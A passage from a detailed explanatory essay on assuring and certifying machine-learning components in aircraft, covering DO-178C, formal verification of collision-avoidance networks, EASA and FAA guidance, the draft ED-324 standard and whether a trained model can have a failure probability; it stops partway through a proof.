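Much of the standard still applies to machine learning. Developers can plan the work, control versions of the data and weights, audit their process and test the finished program on its target computer as they would with any software. Dmitriev and colleagues judge the planning, configuration-management and quality-assurance objectives achievable at every assurance level, though the size of the data sets makes version control harder. The system-level objectives in ARP4754A also survive because they treat each component as a black box. Conventional assurance works in full if machine learning is only a design aid. In AVSI's example, a learning program tunes the settings of a flight-control loop, and engineers then fix those settings in a conventional controller and verify it in the usual way.

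Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers can meet every existing level D objective for a trained model that runs on the aircraft. They consider only networks trained before entry into service and frozen afterwards, and they leave the operating system and other conventional code to the normal rules. Their main assumption is that training belongs to system development, before software development begins, so the software team receives a finished model. They treat this model as the low-level requirements, following an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, where engineers design a function as an executable diagram and derive the code from it. A programmer can implement a network directly because it is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations.

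Under this arrangement, all the troublesome evidence falls under objectives that do not apply at level D. Only nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply at that level, and none of the nine requires developers to review low-level requirements, trace them or measure structural coverage. Developers must still write high-level requirements in ordinary text, such as the accuracy that a runway-sign detector must reach, and check that these are consistent and traceable to the system's needs. They must also test the program against these requirements under normal and abnormal conditions, but a network can pass all of this without anyone understanding its weights.

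The argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it succeeds mainly because level D requires so little evidence about a program's internals. The most important evidence would be a statistical test of whether a detector meets its required accuracy, and DO-178C gives no guidance on such a test, including how many images it would need. Level D software can contribute to nothing worse than a minor failure condition. At level C, the low-level objectives apply and the tracing and coverage problems return. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that researchers have since shown that a few applications, including runway-sign recognition, are compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. They say standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

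### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can establish more than testing where engineers have something precise to prove. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory, such as a weak left turn or a strong right turn, in each possible encounter. In flight, the system looks up the current encounter and selects the advisory with the highest score. The original score tables need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Even a heavily reduced version of the table for horizontal maneuvers exceeds two gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the scores. Unlike a runway detector, these networks have a specification independent of their training.

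The properties to be proved have the form

for every input x in a region D, the output f(x) satisfies φ

D might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close by on the left, and φ might require that "strong left" does not get the highest score. Reluplex, a solver built by Guy Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in D for which the network's equations give an output that violates φ. If each neuron were fixed as on or off, every equation would be linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, could solve the problem. Reluplex starts with the linear part, repairs values that break the on-off rule, and splits the problem into separate cases when repair is not enough. If no case has a solution, φ holds for every input in D, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. Otherwise, the solution is an input on which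 the network fails.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten important safety properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A network can satisfy all ten and still, in many other encounters, give a different advisory from the lookup table it approximates.

The main technical limit is network size. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially. Other tools use abstract interpretation, which calculates outer bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. This is faster and never wrongly declares a property proved, but the bounds may be too loose to show whether the property holds. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete (always able to decide) and scalable. In 2026, they still considered Reluplex practical only for small networks and limited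 regions of input.

One example of a "small" model is a research model for keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline. To analyse it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, its developers cropped the camera images, removed the colour and shrank each one to 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

The other limit is the shortage of properties to prove. For image classifiers, researchers usually check local robustness, which requires the network N to give the same answer for every image x within a small distance δ of a chosen image x₀:

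if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

A robustness check rules out sudden changes of answer near x₀, but a network that mistakes a motorway for a runway can still pass if it makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Goodloe suggests that so much research concentrates on robustness partly because few other actionable specifications exist.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace on a less demanding application, a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. The partners used formal methods and supporting statistics to check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. They showed that such checks can support several objectives in EASA's learning assurance guidance (its planned activities for justifying confidence in a trained model), but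 concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### Storing every mistake

If the correct answers form a finite table, engineers can check every entry instead of using the solver. In a Safety Net, they train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every listed input and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program first looks for the current input among the stored exceptions and uses the network only if the input is not there. A less accurate network is equally safe but needs a longer list of exceptions.

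Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained and tested each network on the same complete set of points. This would be a serious mistake in ordinary machine learning, but here there are no unseen inputs to generalise to. The results were:

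| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed inputs | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain table with one byte per input | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that they say a table-based ACAS X needs (one MiB is about a million bytes). The last row, calculated from the number of inputs, is a fairer comparison. The simplified systems have only five and nine possible advisories, so a table could store the answer for each input in one byte and would be smaller than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, less than the plain table needs. They also estimate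 that a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion inputs in each of its parts, compared with 53,792 in each part of the horizontal system. The method may save much more memory at that scale, but they have not built a system of that size.

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. Real distances and angles vary continuously, so the program rounds each situation to the nearest listed point, and the proof does not show that the answer for that point is right for the actual situation. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided this gap by dividing the input space into 304,000 boxes and using formal tools to check each box as a whole. To keep the task manageable, its designers fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time to closest approach to zero.

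This approach cannot work for camera images. Even the shrunken 8-by-16 runway image, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, has 256¹²⁸ possible values, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nobody could list them all, and no table gives the right answer for each.

### Arguing from three properties

Another response is to drop the fixed list of objectives and ask the developer for an argument. A working group supported by the FAA and NASA reduced what the developer must show to three Overarching Properties. Intent means the written definition of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what people want from it. Correctness means the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect. The developer breaks the argument for each property into premises and attaches evidence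 to them. The FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance, so using them for machine learning is still research.

Luettig and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart tried this on ADIMA, a system that identifies devices plugged into a shared aircraft computer. In the trial, the devices were LED lamps of four colours. ADIMA measures a lamp's voltage at several currents. One small network, an autoencoder, reconstructs the measurements and rejects the device if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the device is unlike those used in training. A second network then identifies the lamp's colour. The developers considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A.

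The colour classifier made no mistakes on its training and validation data. However, it also output a colour every time it was given an electric motor or an empty socket, usually with full confidence, so the system depended on the autoencoder to reject them. The autoencoder did so, but it also classed 14% of new lamps as aged and 16.5% of aged lamps as new. The developers accepted both error rates, partly because an aged lamp still lights. The temperature tests later included a different type of green lamp that electrically resembled a blue one, and neither network detected the difference.

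That lamp illustrates where the argument was incomplete. The developers used "defeaters" to mark the points where they could not adequately answer an objection. They could not show that their operational design domain listed everything that mattered, that the data represented it properly, or that they had thought of every kind of device someone might plug in. They had no accepted measure of when they had tested enough. For innocuity, they could not be sure that they had found every source of unintended behaviour. These problems were unresolved even for a system that tells lamps apart by a single simple curve, and they will presumably be harder to resolve for a camera system.

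In research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a camera system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (DAL A is assurance level A). Their hypothetical aircraft has three cameras, each feeding a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline after touchdown and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight-management system combines the estimates and steers. The example network uses 128-pixel images and was trained on 179,327 views of a single simulated runway. Its error on night images was four to six times its error in other conditions.

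Paul and colleagues' argument for intent requires the training data to suit the foreseeable operating conditions. For correctness, it requires a separate dataset that the developers have not used, so that neither development nor the final check can influence the other. Innocuity needed a different approach because nobody can identify the part of a network that the requirements do not call for. Engineers are instead asked to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including ordinary wrong answers on new images. They must then control each one through a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. In the example, the flight-management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

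This moves some of the burden to conventional equipment, which existing standards can handle. But the argument is only as complete as the list of hazards, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the list complete for a system operating in the real world. The disagreement check also fails if the networks make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs sometimes did. Luettig and colleagues ask how developers could make models different enough through their training data, structure or starting values, and find no established answer.

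Paul and colleagues state what must be shown for each premise but leave engineers to decide how, and they do not present the evidence for the runway system. They leave open how to recognise abnormal images, how to test whether a data set represents complex operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. They also ask how to assign a model a failure probability, as is done for a conventional sensor, so that engineers can write requirements to deal with its failures.

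## What the European and American authorities ask of machine learning

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a binding aviation rule on how to assure a trained model. EASA has proposed one and offers interim guidance for applicants. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is finishing an industry standard for the same purpose. The FAA handles each project separately and is working out which properties of a model applicants should measure. All three keep much of fault elimination and add statistical evidence about the trained model, but they differ on how much weight to give each.

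### From two studies to a proposed rule

EASA's approach grew out of two studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based guidance for aircraft. The first ended with a report in March 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA and Daedalean say it investigated whether neural networks could be used in safety-critical systems, whether their performance could be guaranteed, and how far existing guidance applied to them. The second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA took its W-shaped development process from these studies, along with a worked example of a visual landing system that is still in its guidance.

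EASA released its own draft guidance for comment in the spring of 2021. In a passage that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA wrote that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process, and that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would also perform adequately on new operational data. Most of EASA's later objectives for trained models concern this problem, known as generalisation.

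The finished guidance appeared in December 2021 as a concept paper on Level 1 applications, and Issue 02 added Level 2 in March 2024. The levels describe how much a system does without a person. A Level 1 system helps someone gather information, analyse it or decide. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention during operation. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on what a failure could cause. A Level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still need a high assurance level if bad advice at the wrong moment would be dangerous.

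EASA's concept paper is not a rule, and in the foreword to Issue 02 EASA describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. However, EASA can refer to the paper in a certification review item, which sets out how it will handle a particular question in one project. An objective can therefore become a condition of one approval while remaining optional for everyone else. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has already used the paper this way with several aircraft and equipment manufacturers.

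The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, moved EASA from guidance to rulemaking. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 amends the regulation that governs EASA's work. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications on "AI trustworthiness" and draft means of compliance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The draft is a general framework, and EASA plans a second NPA to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other areas.

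On 3 June 2026 EASA released another concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored rules and knowledge). EASA accepted comments until 12 August and describes the document as the last concept paper in its current plan (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03 is draft guidance on future applications, and NPA 2025-07 is the text closest to becoming a requirement.

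### The W-shaped process

The definition of learning assurance, the core of the European approach, has two parts. The first closely follows the definition of development assurance and requires planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The second adds that the ML component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and generalise well enough to new inputs. The second part therefore allows for a model that is sometimes wrong even after its developers have corrected every error they found. The definition does not mention a probability of failure.

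Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V. The left side descends from the requirements for the aircraft to the detailed design, and the right side climbs back up through tests that compare each product with the requirements at the same height. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a detector of "no entry" signs on taxiways, the process would run roughly like this:

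1. Engineers write the component's requirements, such as the share of signs that it must detect, and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label images, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and check that the images are accurate and represent the domain.
3. They choose the form of the model, the performance measures and the training tools, and then train the model.
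4. They measure the trained model on the test set and examine how well it generalises and how it reacts to disturbed inputs. EASA calls this learning process verification.
5. They convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model, which EASA calls the inference model. (Inference is the use of a trained model, as opposed to its training.)
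7. They verify the data and the learning as a whole, and then check the finished component against the requirements they wrote at the start.

The later steps follow the order in EASA's concept paper, which also requires configuration management and quality assurance.

Converting a trained model to run on an aircraft can change its answers, so the conversion needs its own check. Developers train the model on powerful computers and then have to fit it into a much smaller one, often by deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits. The converted network may then miss a sign that the original only just recognised. The draft industry standard has the training team give the team that builds the aircraft software a "model description". This description omits settings that matter only during training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The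 second team must then preserve the model's "semantics", meaning roughly that the same input still gives the same output. Semantics preservation is open to interpretation, and the guidance deliberately prescribes no tool or method, so *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a precise definition. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to assess semantics preservation after integration because they cannot confirm it by checking software items one at a time.

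If the aircraft computer is changed later, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. The applicant must analyse which objectives the change affects.

### What an applicant has to show

Issue 02 gives its objectives codes that begin with DM for data and LM for learning. These are the ones that bear most directly on measured performance:

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
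| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Define performance measures and evaluate the model on independent data that reflect the conditions of use |
| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the assurance case relies on them |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds |
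| LM-06 | Document every change to the model between training and use, and show that none degrades its behaviour |
| LM-16 | Show that verification of the trained model is complete across the operational design domain |

EASA may not keep these codes in its final rules. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the agency keeping some of its ethics objectives and moving others to different headings.

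EASA lets applicants choose performance measures that suit the function and sets no general pass mark. Applicants then show, on data not used in development, that the model meets its targets under all foreseeable conditions. For example, a sign detector might have to find 98% of signs, while a model that predicts fuel use might have a limit on its average error in kilograms.

LM-04 comes closest to reliability quantification. For the sign detector, a generalisation bound might be that, with 99% confidence, it misses no more than 2% of the signs in its operational design domain. EASA leaves both the figure and the method to the applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the method to combine theoretical analysis, such as measures of the model's complexity, with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. EASA acknowledged in Issue 02 that its means of compliance were unfinished. It planned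 to complete them with research results, especially from the EU-funded MLEAP project on machine-learning approval, and with experience from certification projects and the industry standard.

Robustness is a separate requirement because a model with a low average error can still perform badly on a few inputs. The applicant must show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not cause large changes in the output, and must examine unusual and adverse conditions. Christensen and colleagues read these objectives as requiring evidence across the whole operational design domain, including its edges and rare combinations of conditions. They conclude that statistical testing alone cannot be enough, since no finite test set can show that a model is correct on every input. They are right about correctness on every input, but a finite test set can support a generalisation bound, which is a weaker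 claim about average error. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, so an applicant with a good bound must still show robustness.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests finding gaps in an operational design domain by dividing it into small boxes and checking how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. Dividing three conditions, such as visibility, sun angle and distance, into ten intervals each gives 1,000 boxes. Ten conditions would give ten billion, and most would contain no data. An applicant would have to group conditions or argue that some combinations cannot occur, and a reviewer would have to judge whether those choices had hidden a gap.

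Applicants must also connect the model's performance to the safety of the aircraft. Issue 02 has a separate set of objectives for safety assessment (prefixed SA). In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask what risk the AI system introduces, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how that evidence is linked to the safety assessment. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a safety engineer can learn little from a 98% detection rate until someone has worked out what happens after the model misses a sign.

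EASA also requires explanations of a model's output for engineers, investigators and pilots. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, as with most large networks, EASA expects the applicant to add other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

### Limits on assurance level

The authorities exclude the most dangerous applications for now. EASA's guidance initially excludes ML components that contain items at assurance level A or B, and accepts only offline supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to short operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. It applies even when the component is a small part of a larger system, because the component must meet the full rigour of its own assigned level. According to EASA statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, also initially limit how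 critical an AI system may be and do not permit safety-related systems to go on learning in service.

The draft industry standard stops at level C. The FAA recommends starting with even less critical uses, such as advisory functions at level D.

These limits have a statistical consequence, although neither authority gives it as the reason. If an ML component can cause a major failure condition by itself, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour applies to it. By the rule for failure-free testing, showing with 99% confidence that the component meets this limit takes about 460,000 hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate that in eight weeks, but they would need 15 years for the hazardous limit, which goes with level B. At level D, the reference figure of 10⁻³ would take about 4,600 hours, or a little over six months on one test unit. Level C is therefore about the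 highest level that direct testing could support before a system enters service, provided that the test conditions are realistic and somebody can recognise every failure.

### The draft industry standard

SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. Its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, would give developers a detailed process that both authorities could recognise as a means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises Draft 7, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only with models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze. An applicant begins with the usual functional hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if that assessment gives a level above C, or the equivalent for ground systems. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

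The standard adds a layer between ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards, DO-178C and DO-254, and leaves all three unchanged. The new layer begins where system engineers assign a function to an ML component, which may consist of several software and hardware items or be only part of a program. Developers write the component's requirements and architecture, prepare the data, and design and train the model. They also have to validate the requirements and verify the data and the trained model before the ordinary software and hardware processes begin.

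Draft 7 combines two views of safety that are not obviously compatible. The committee describes its approach as performance-based because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It considers only the supporting hardware, such as sensors, memory and graphics processors, to fail at random.

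The two views are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. If the requirement is to find 98% of signs, a detector that finds 98.5% is correct, and the rest of the system has to handle the signs it misses. On this reading, a measured error rate helps engineers decide whether the model is acceptable, but they still do not assign the model a random failure rate as they would a piece of hardware. The safety engineer therefore knows the proportion of wrong answers but has no obvious place for it in the fault tree.

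The committee has repeatedly missed its publication dates. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's consultation ran from 1 August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The plan then was to hold a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The reference list of *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records it as unpublished on 2 October, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

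The supporting material is also delayed. In 2025 the committee planned to publish a report of worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it for June 2027, along with a report of supporting information and another on reinforcement learning. The first users of the standard may have to interpret it without these reports.

The committee's presentation gives the number of ballot comments but not their subjects. The main disagreements can still be seen in the committee's results and the authorities' positions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, so the first issue stops at level C. They also report that the FAA has reservations about the document's overall emphasis and that EASA has its own conditions.

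### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA began formal work on the subject around 2022, later than EASA, and started from applications instead of a general framework. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and used what it learned to write its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap is a strategy and contains no detailed certification requirements. It recommends using existing safety processes wherever they work and introducing AI gradually, in low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI.

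Another of the roadmap's principles is to avoid personifying AI. The people who design a system remain accountable for it, and they must be able to trace its decisions to requirements. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements, so traceability has to mean something looser, such as tracing each requirement to a test of the whole component.

When a project raises a question that existing methods cannot resolve, the FAA and the applicant work it out in an issue paper, a project document that records the question and the agreed means of compliance. Collins Aerospace used this process for a level D function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, starting with a white paper on the network's design, training data and test results. An issue paper settles the question for that project without setting a general rule for later applicants.

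The closest thing to a general list of technical expectations came from the FAA's meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six characteristics of a trained model:

| Characteristic | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to develop it |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, both inside its operational design domain (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour) |
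| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is used for prediction |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover the range of valid inputs |

The FAA expects each applicant to turn these characteristics into requirements for its own system and then show that the deployed system meets them. Like EASA, it has no common threshold.

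Most of the list has a counterpart in the European objectives. Expected error corresponds closely to generalisation error, sensitivity to robustness, and data completeness to EASA's coverage of the operational design domain. Comparing precision with expected error would also show whether a model has learned its development data well but generalises poorly.

"Level of confidence" is less clear. It could mean the statistical confidence behind a test result, such as 99% confidence that a detector misses no more than 2% of signs, or a network's score for a single output, such as 0.99 for one image. An applicant would need to know which meaning the FAA intended, because a network can give a high score to a wrong answer, as the lamp classifier did in the trial by Luettig and colleagues.

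The FAA appears to have issued no general guidance on trained models in 2026, though American research has continued. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report in the US National Transportation Library, reviews methods for verifying and validating such systems and describes uncertainty about how to use and certify them with confidence. The work behind it ended in September 2024, so it is weak evidence of the FAA's current position.

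### Process or finished model

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 stresses the development process over evaluation of the deployed model, and EUROCAE did announce the 2025 draft as a "Process Standard". The FAA approves conventional software largely on evidence about its development, but such evidence is weaker for a machine-learning model because nobody can review the weights. Two teams could follow the same training process with equal care and get models with different error rates, and only measurements would reveal the difference.

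However, the measurements depend on the process that produced them. If a sign detector's test images came from the same few airports as its training images, or had already helped developers choose between versions, its score would be too favourable. Neither problem is visible in the score, so an assessor also needs evidence about the process, namely records of where the images came from, who had access to them and when.

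The FAA and EASA are closer on this point than the dispute over the standard suggests. The FAA's list includes the completeness of the data. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model that will fly. Under LM-03, applicants need to qualify the training tools only if they claim credit for them. It is still unsettled how much process evidence a developer must produce when the finished model has already performed well in a sound test. Settling this would require specifying how good the test must be, which Draft 7 and the FAA's six characteristics both leave to individual projects.

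EASA's main concern is getting ED-324 in time to support RMT.0742, the rulemaking task that produced NPA 2025-07. It has already had to publish that proposal without a finished standard. EASA will recognise ED-324 only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic management, covers the whole path from the model to the complete ML component, and reflects a wide range of industry practice, with experience from several applications.

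If the two authorities fail to agree, manufacturers could have to prepare two sets of evidence for one system, which would be expensive. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that the cost could rule out the technology. They recommend that both authorities recognise ED-324 once it is published, run joint pilot projects and use the existing EU–US safety agreement to accept each other's findings. In the meantime, they advise developers to build components that can satisfy whichever authority is stricter on each point.

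### Comments on the proposal and the second NPA

The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. Industry and pilots' groups have stated their views elsewhere, but they address measured performance only indirectly.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It considers "black boxes" unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading would exclude most deep neural networks, however low their measured error. The association also worries that a system may stop giving answers at the limits of its operational design domain, or make up answers without warning the user. A low average error inside the domain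 would not address that concern.

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, wants regulators to build on existing frameworks, add requirements only where they find real gaps, and start with small applications. It also argues that bias and discrimination are outside aviation safety regulators' remit, whereas EASA's proposal includes an ethics assessment. AIA's position is close to the FAA's roadmap, but it leaves open whether generalisation bounds are necessary.

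EASA told Halldale that the proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Developers would also have to keep their datasets independent of one another and show that the data represent the conditions of use. These duties would continue after approval, so an operator would have to check whether the performance measured before certification holds in service.

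The second NPA was due in 2026 but had not yet appeared when AVweb reported in September. EASA's terms of reference for the task list many regulations it must connect, including those on aircrew licensing, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes, together with all related certification specifications and means of compliance. For aircraft systems, EASA will have to explain how a generalisation bound or any other performance figure fits with CS 25.1309, under which failure probabilities have so far come only from hardware.

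## Whether a trained model can have a failure rate

In 2023 the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee was arguing over whether a trained model can have a failure probability. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, raised the question on a system safety mailing list that August, in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023). A failure mode is a way of going wrong, such as missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there, and a failure rate is how often that happens. Pai reported that opinion was divided in the same way as it is for conventional software.

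He also thought that EASA was contradicting itself. In the draft of Issue 02, EASA said that existing practice treats only hardware as subject to random failure and does not quantify software reliability. A few pages later, it asked applicants to find the "failure/error rates for the ML model" and put them into the fault tree. EASA justified this by saying that machine learning is statistical by nature and brings new sources of uncertainty. In a footnote, it conceded that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis was challenging and needed further work.

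The final Issue 02, published in March 2024, keeps the footnote, but where the draft let applicants estimate "failure rates" from the generalisation error, EASA now refers to the "probability of occurrence" of failure modes. This is more accurate, because a rate is normally per hour and a model's error is per input. A detector that examines ten images a second and gets 2% of them wrong makes 720 mistakes an hour, but that figure is little help in estimating how often an aircraft passes a sign without a warning. The safety assessment still uses a probability, however, so the new wording does not resolve Pai's objection.

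### The case against

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. In a random failure, a physical process such as corrosion or fatigue breaks a part at an unpredictable time. Two identical pumps installed on the same day may fail years apart, and fitting a new pump solves the problem. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design. Every copy contains the fault and fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, so replacing one copy with another does not solve the problem.

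Daniels and Tudor class all software failures as systematic. Programs do not corrode, suffer fatigue or grow fungus, and copies do not vary as manufactured parts do. They therefore say that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. A frozen model fits this description well, because every aircraft carries the same weights and the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong.

This matters in practice because a fleet's mistakes will be concentrated on particular inputs rather than spread out like hardware failures. Suppose a detector reads 999 airport signs correctly and always misses the thousandth, which has faded in an unusual way. If aircraft pass all the signs equally often, the average probability of a miss is one in a thousand. But every aircraft that passes the faded sign misses it, and a second copy of the model on board would miss it too. EASA cautions that such error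 figures are averages and that applicants should account for this.

A stated failure probability could also make developers more tolerant of faults. Under fault elimination, a team that knows its detector misses signs in low sun has a defect to correct. If the requirement allows the detector to miss 2% of signs and it misses 1.5%, the team has met its target and may leave the defect uncorrected. EASA's guidance partly guards against this by suggesting, as an example, that applicants look for the parts of the operational design domain where errors concentrate, and then restrict the system's use or add other protection.

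The standards committee's view that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified seems to support the critics. But on the same slide, from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE allow a correct model to qualify "with or without Open Problem Reports", which are records of known problems still unresolved when an authority approves a product. Together with the committee's reference to "error acceptance", this means a model can count as correct even though its developers know it gets some inputs wrong.

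Conventional software also flies with open problem reports, so fault elimination has never required removing every known fault. This weakens the objection to tolerating faults in a trained model. However, an open problem report describes a particular problem, and engineers can work out its effect on the aircraft, whereas a model's error percentage also covers mistakes that nobody has yet found or described.

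### The case for

In his 2025 paper, Pai accepts that a frozen model is deterministic and that its mistakes are systematic. He argues that it has a failure probability anyway, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive next. Over a long series of random inputs, wrong answers make up a certain proportion of all answers, and he defines the failure probability as that proportion:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x)

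Here f is the model, x is an input and y is the right answer for x. The term 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Pr_X(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

A toy example shows where the randomness comes in. Imagine a camera that can produce only four different images of a sign:

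| Image | Probability in use | 1_f(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Dusk | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Low sun on wet tarmac | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The failure probability is 0.02. The third column contains only ones and zeros, as Daniels and Tudor would expect, so the chance comes entirely from the second column. If the operator moves to a northern airport where low sun on wet tarmac accounts for 10% of images, the failure probability rises to 0.10 even though the model hasn't changed. The failure probability therefore describes the model under particular conditions of use.

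Engineers also define reliability this way elsewhere. *Systematic Failures and Probability* (Schäbe, 2025) takes from a standard textbook the definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs its required function under given conditions for a stated time. This definition does not include wear, but someone must state the conditions.

Pai then proves that this failure probability is the same quantity as the generalisation error that machine-learning engineers already try to estimate. They define the generalisation error as the expected value of a "loss", a score for how bad an answer is, over the inputs and right answers that occur in use. For a model that chooses between two answers, a common choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write R(f) for the generalisation error and Pr(x, y) for the probability that input x occurs with right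 answer y. The proof takes four lines:

1. R(f) = Σₓ Σ_y 1_f(x) · Pr(x, y)
2. R(f) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Σ_y Pr(x, y)
3. R(f) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x)
4. R(f) = Pr(f(x) ≠ y)

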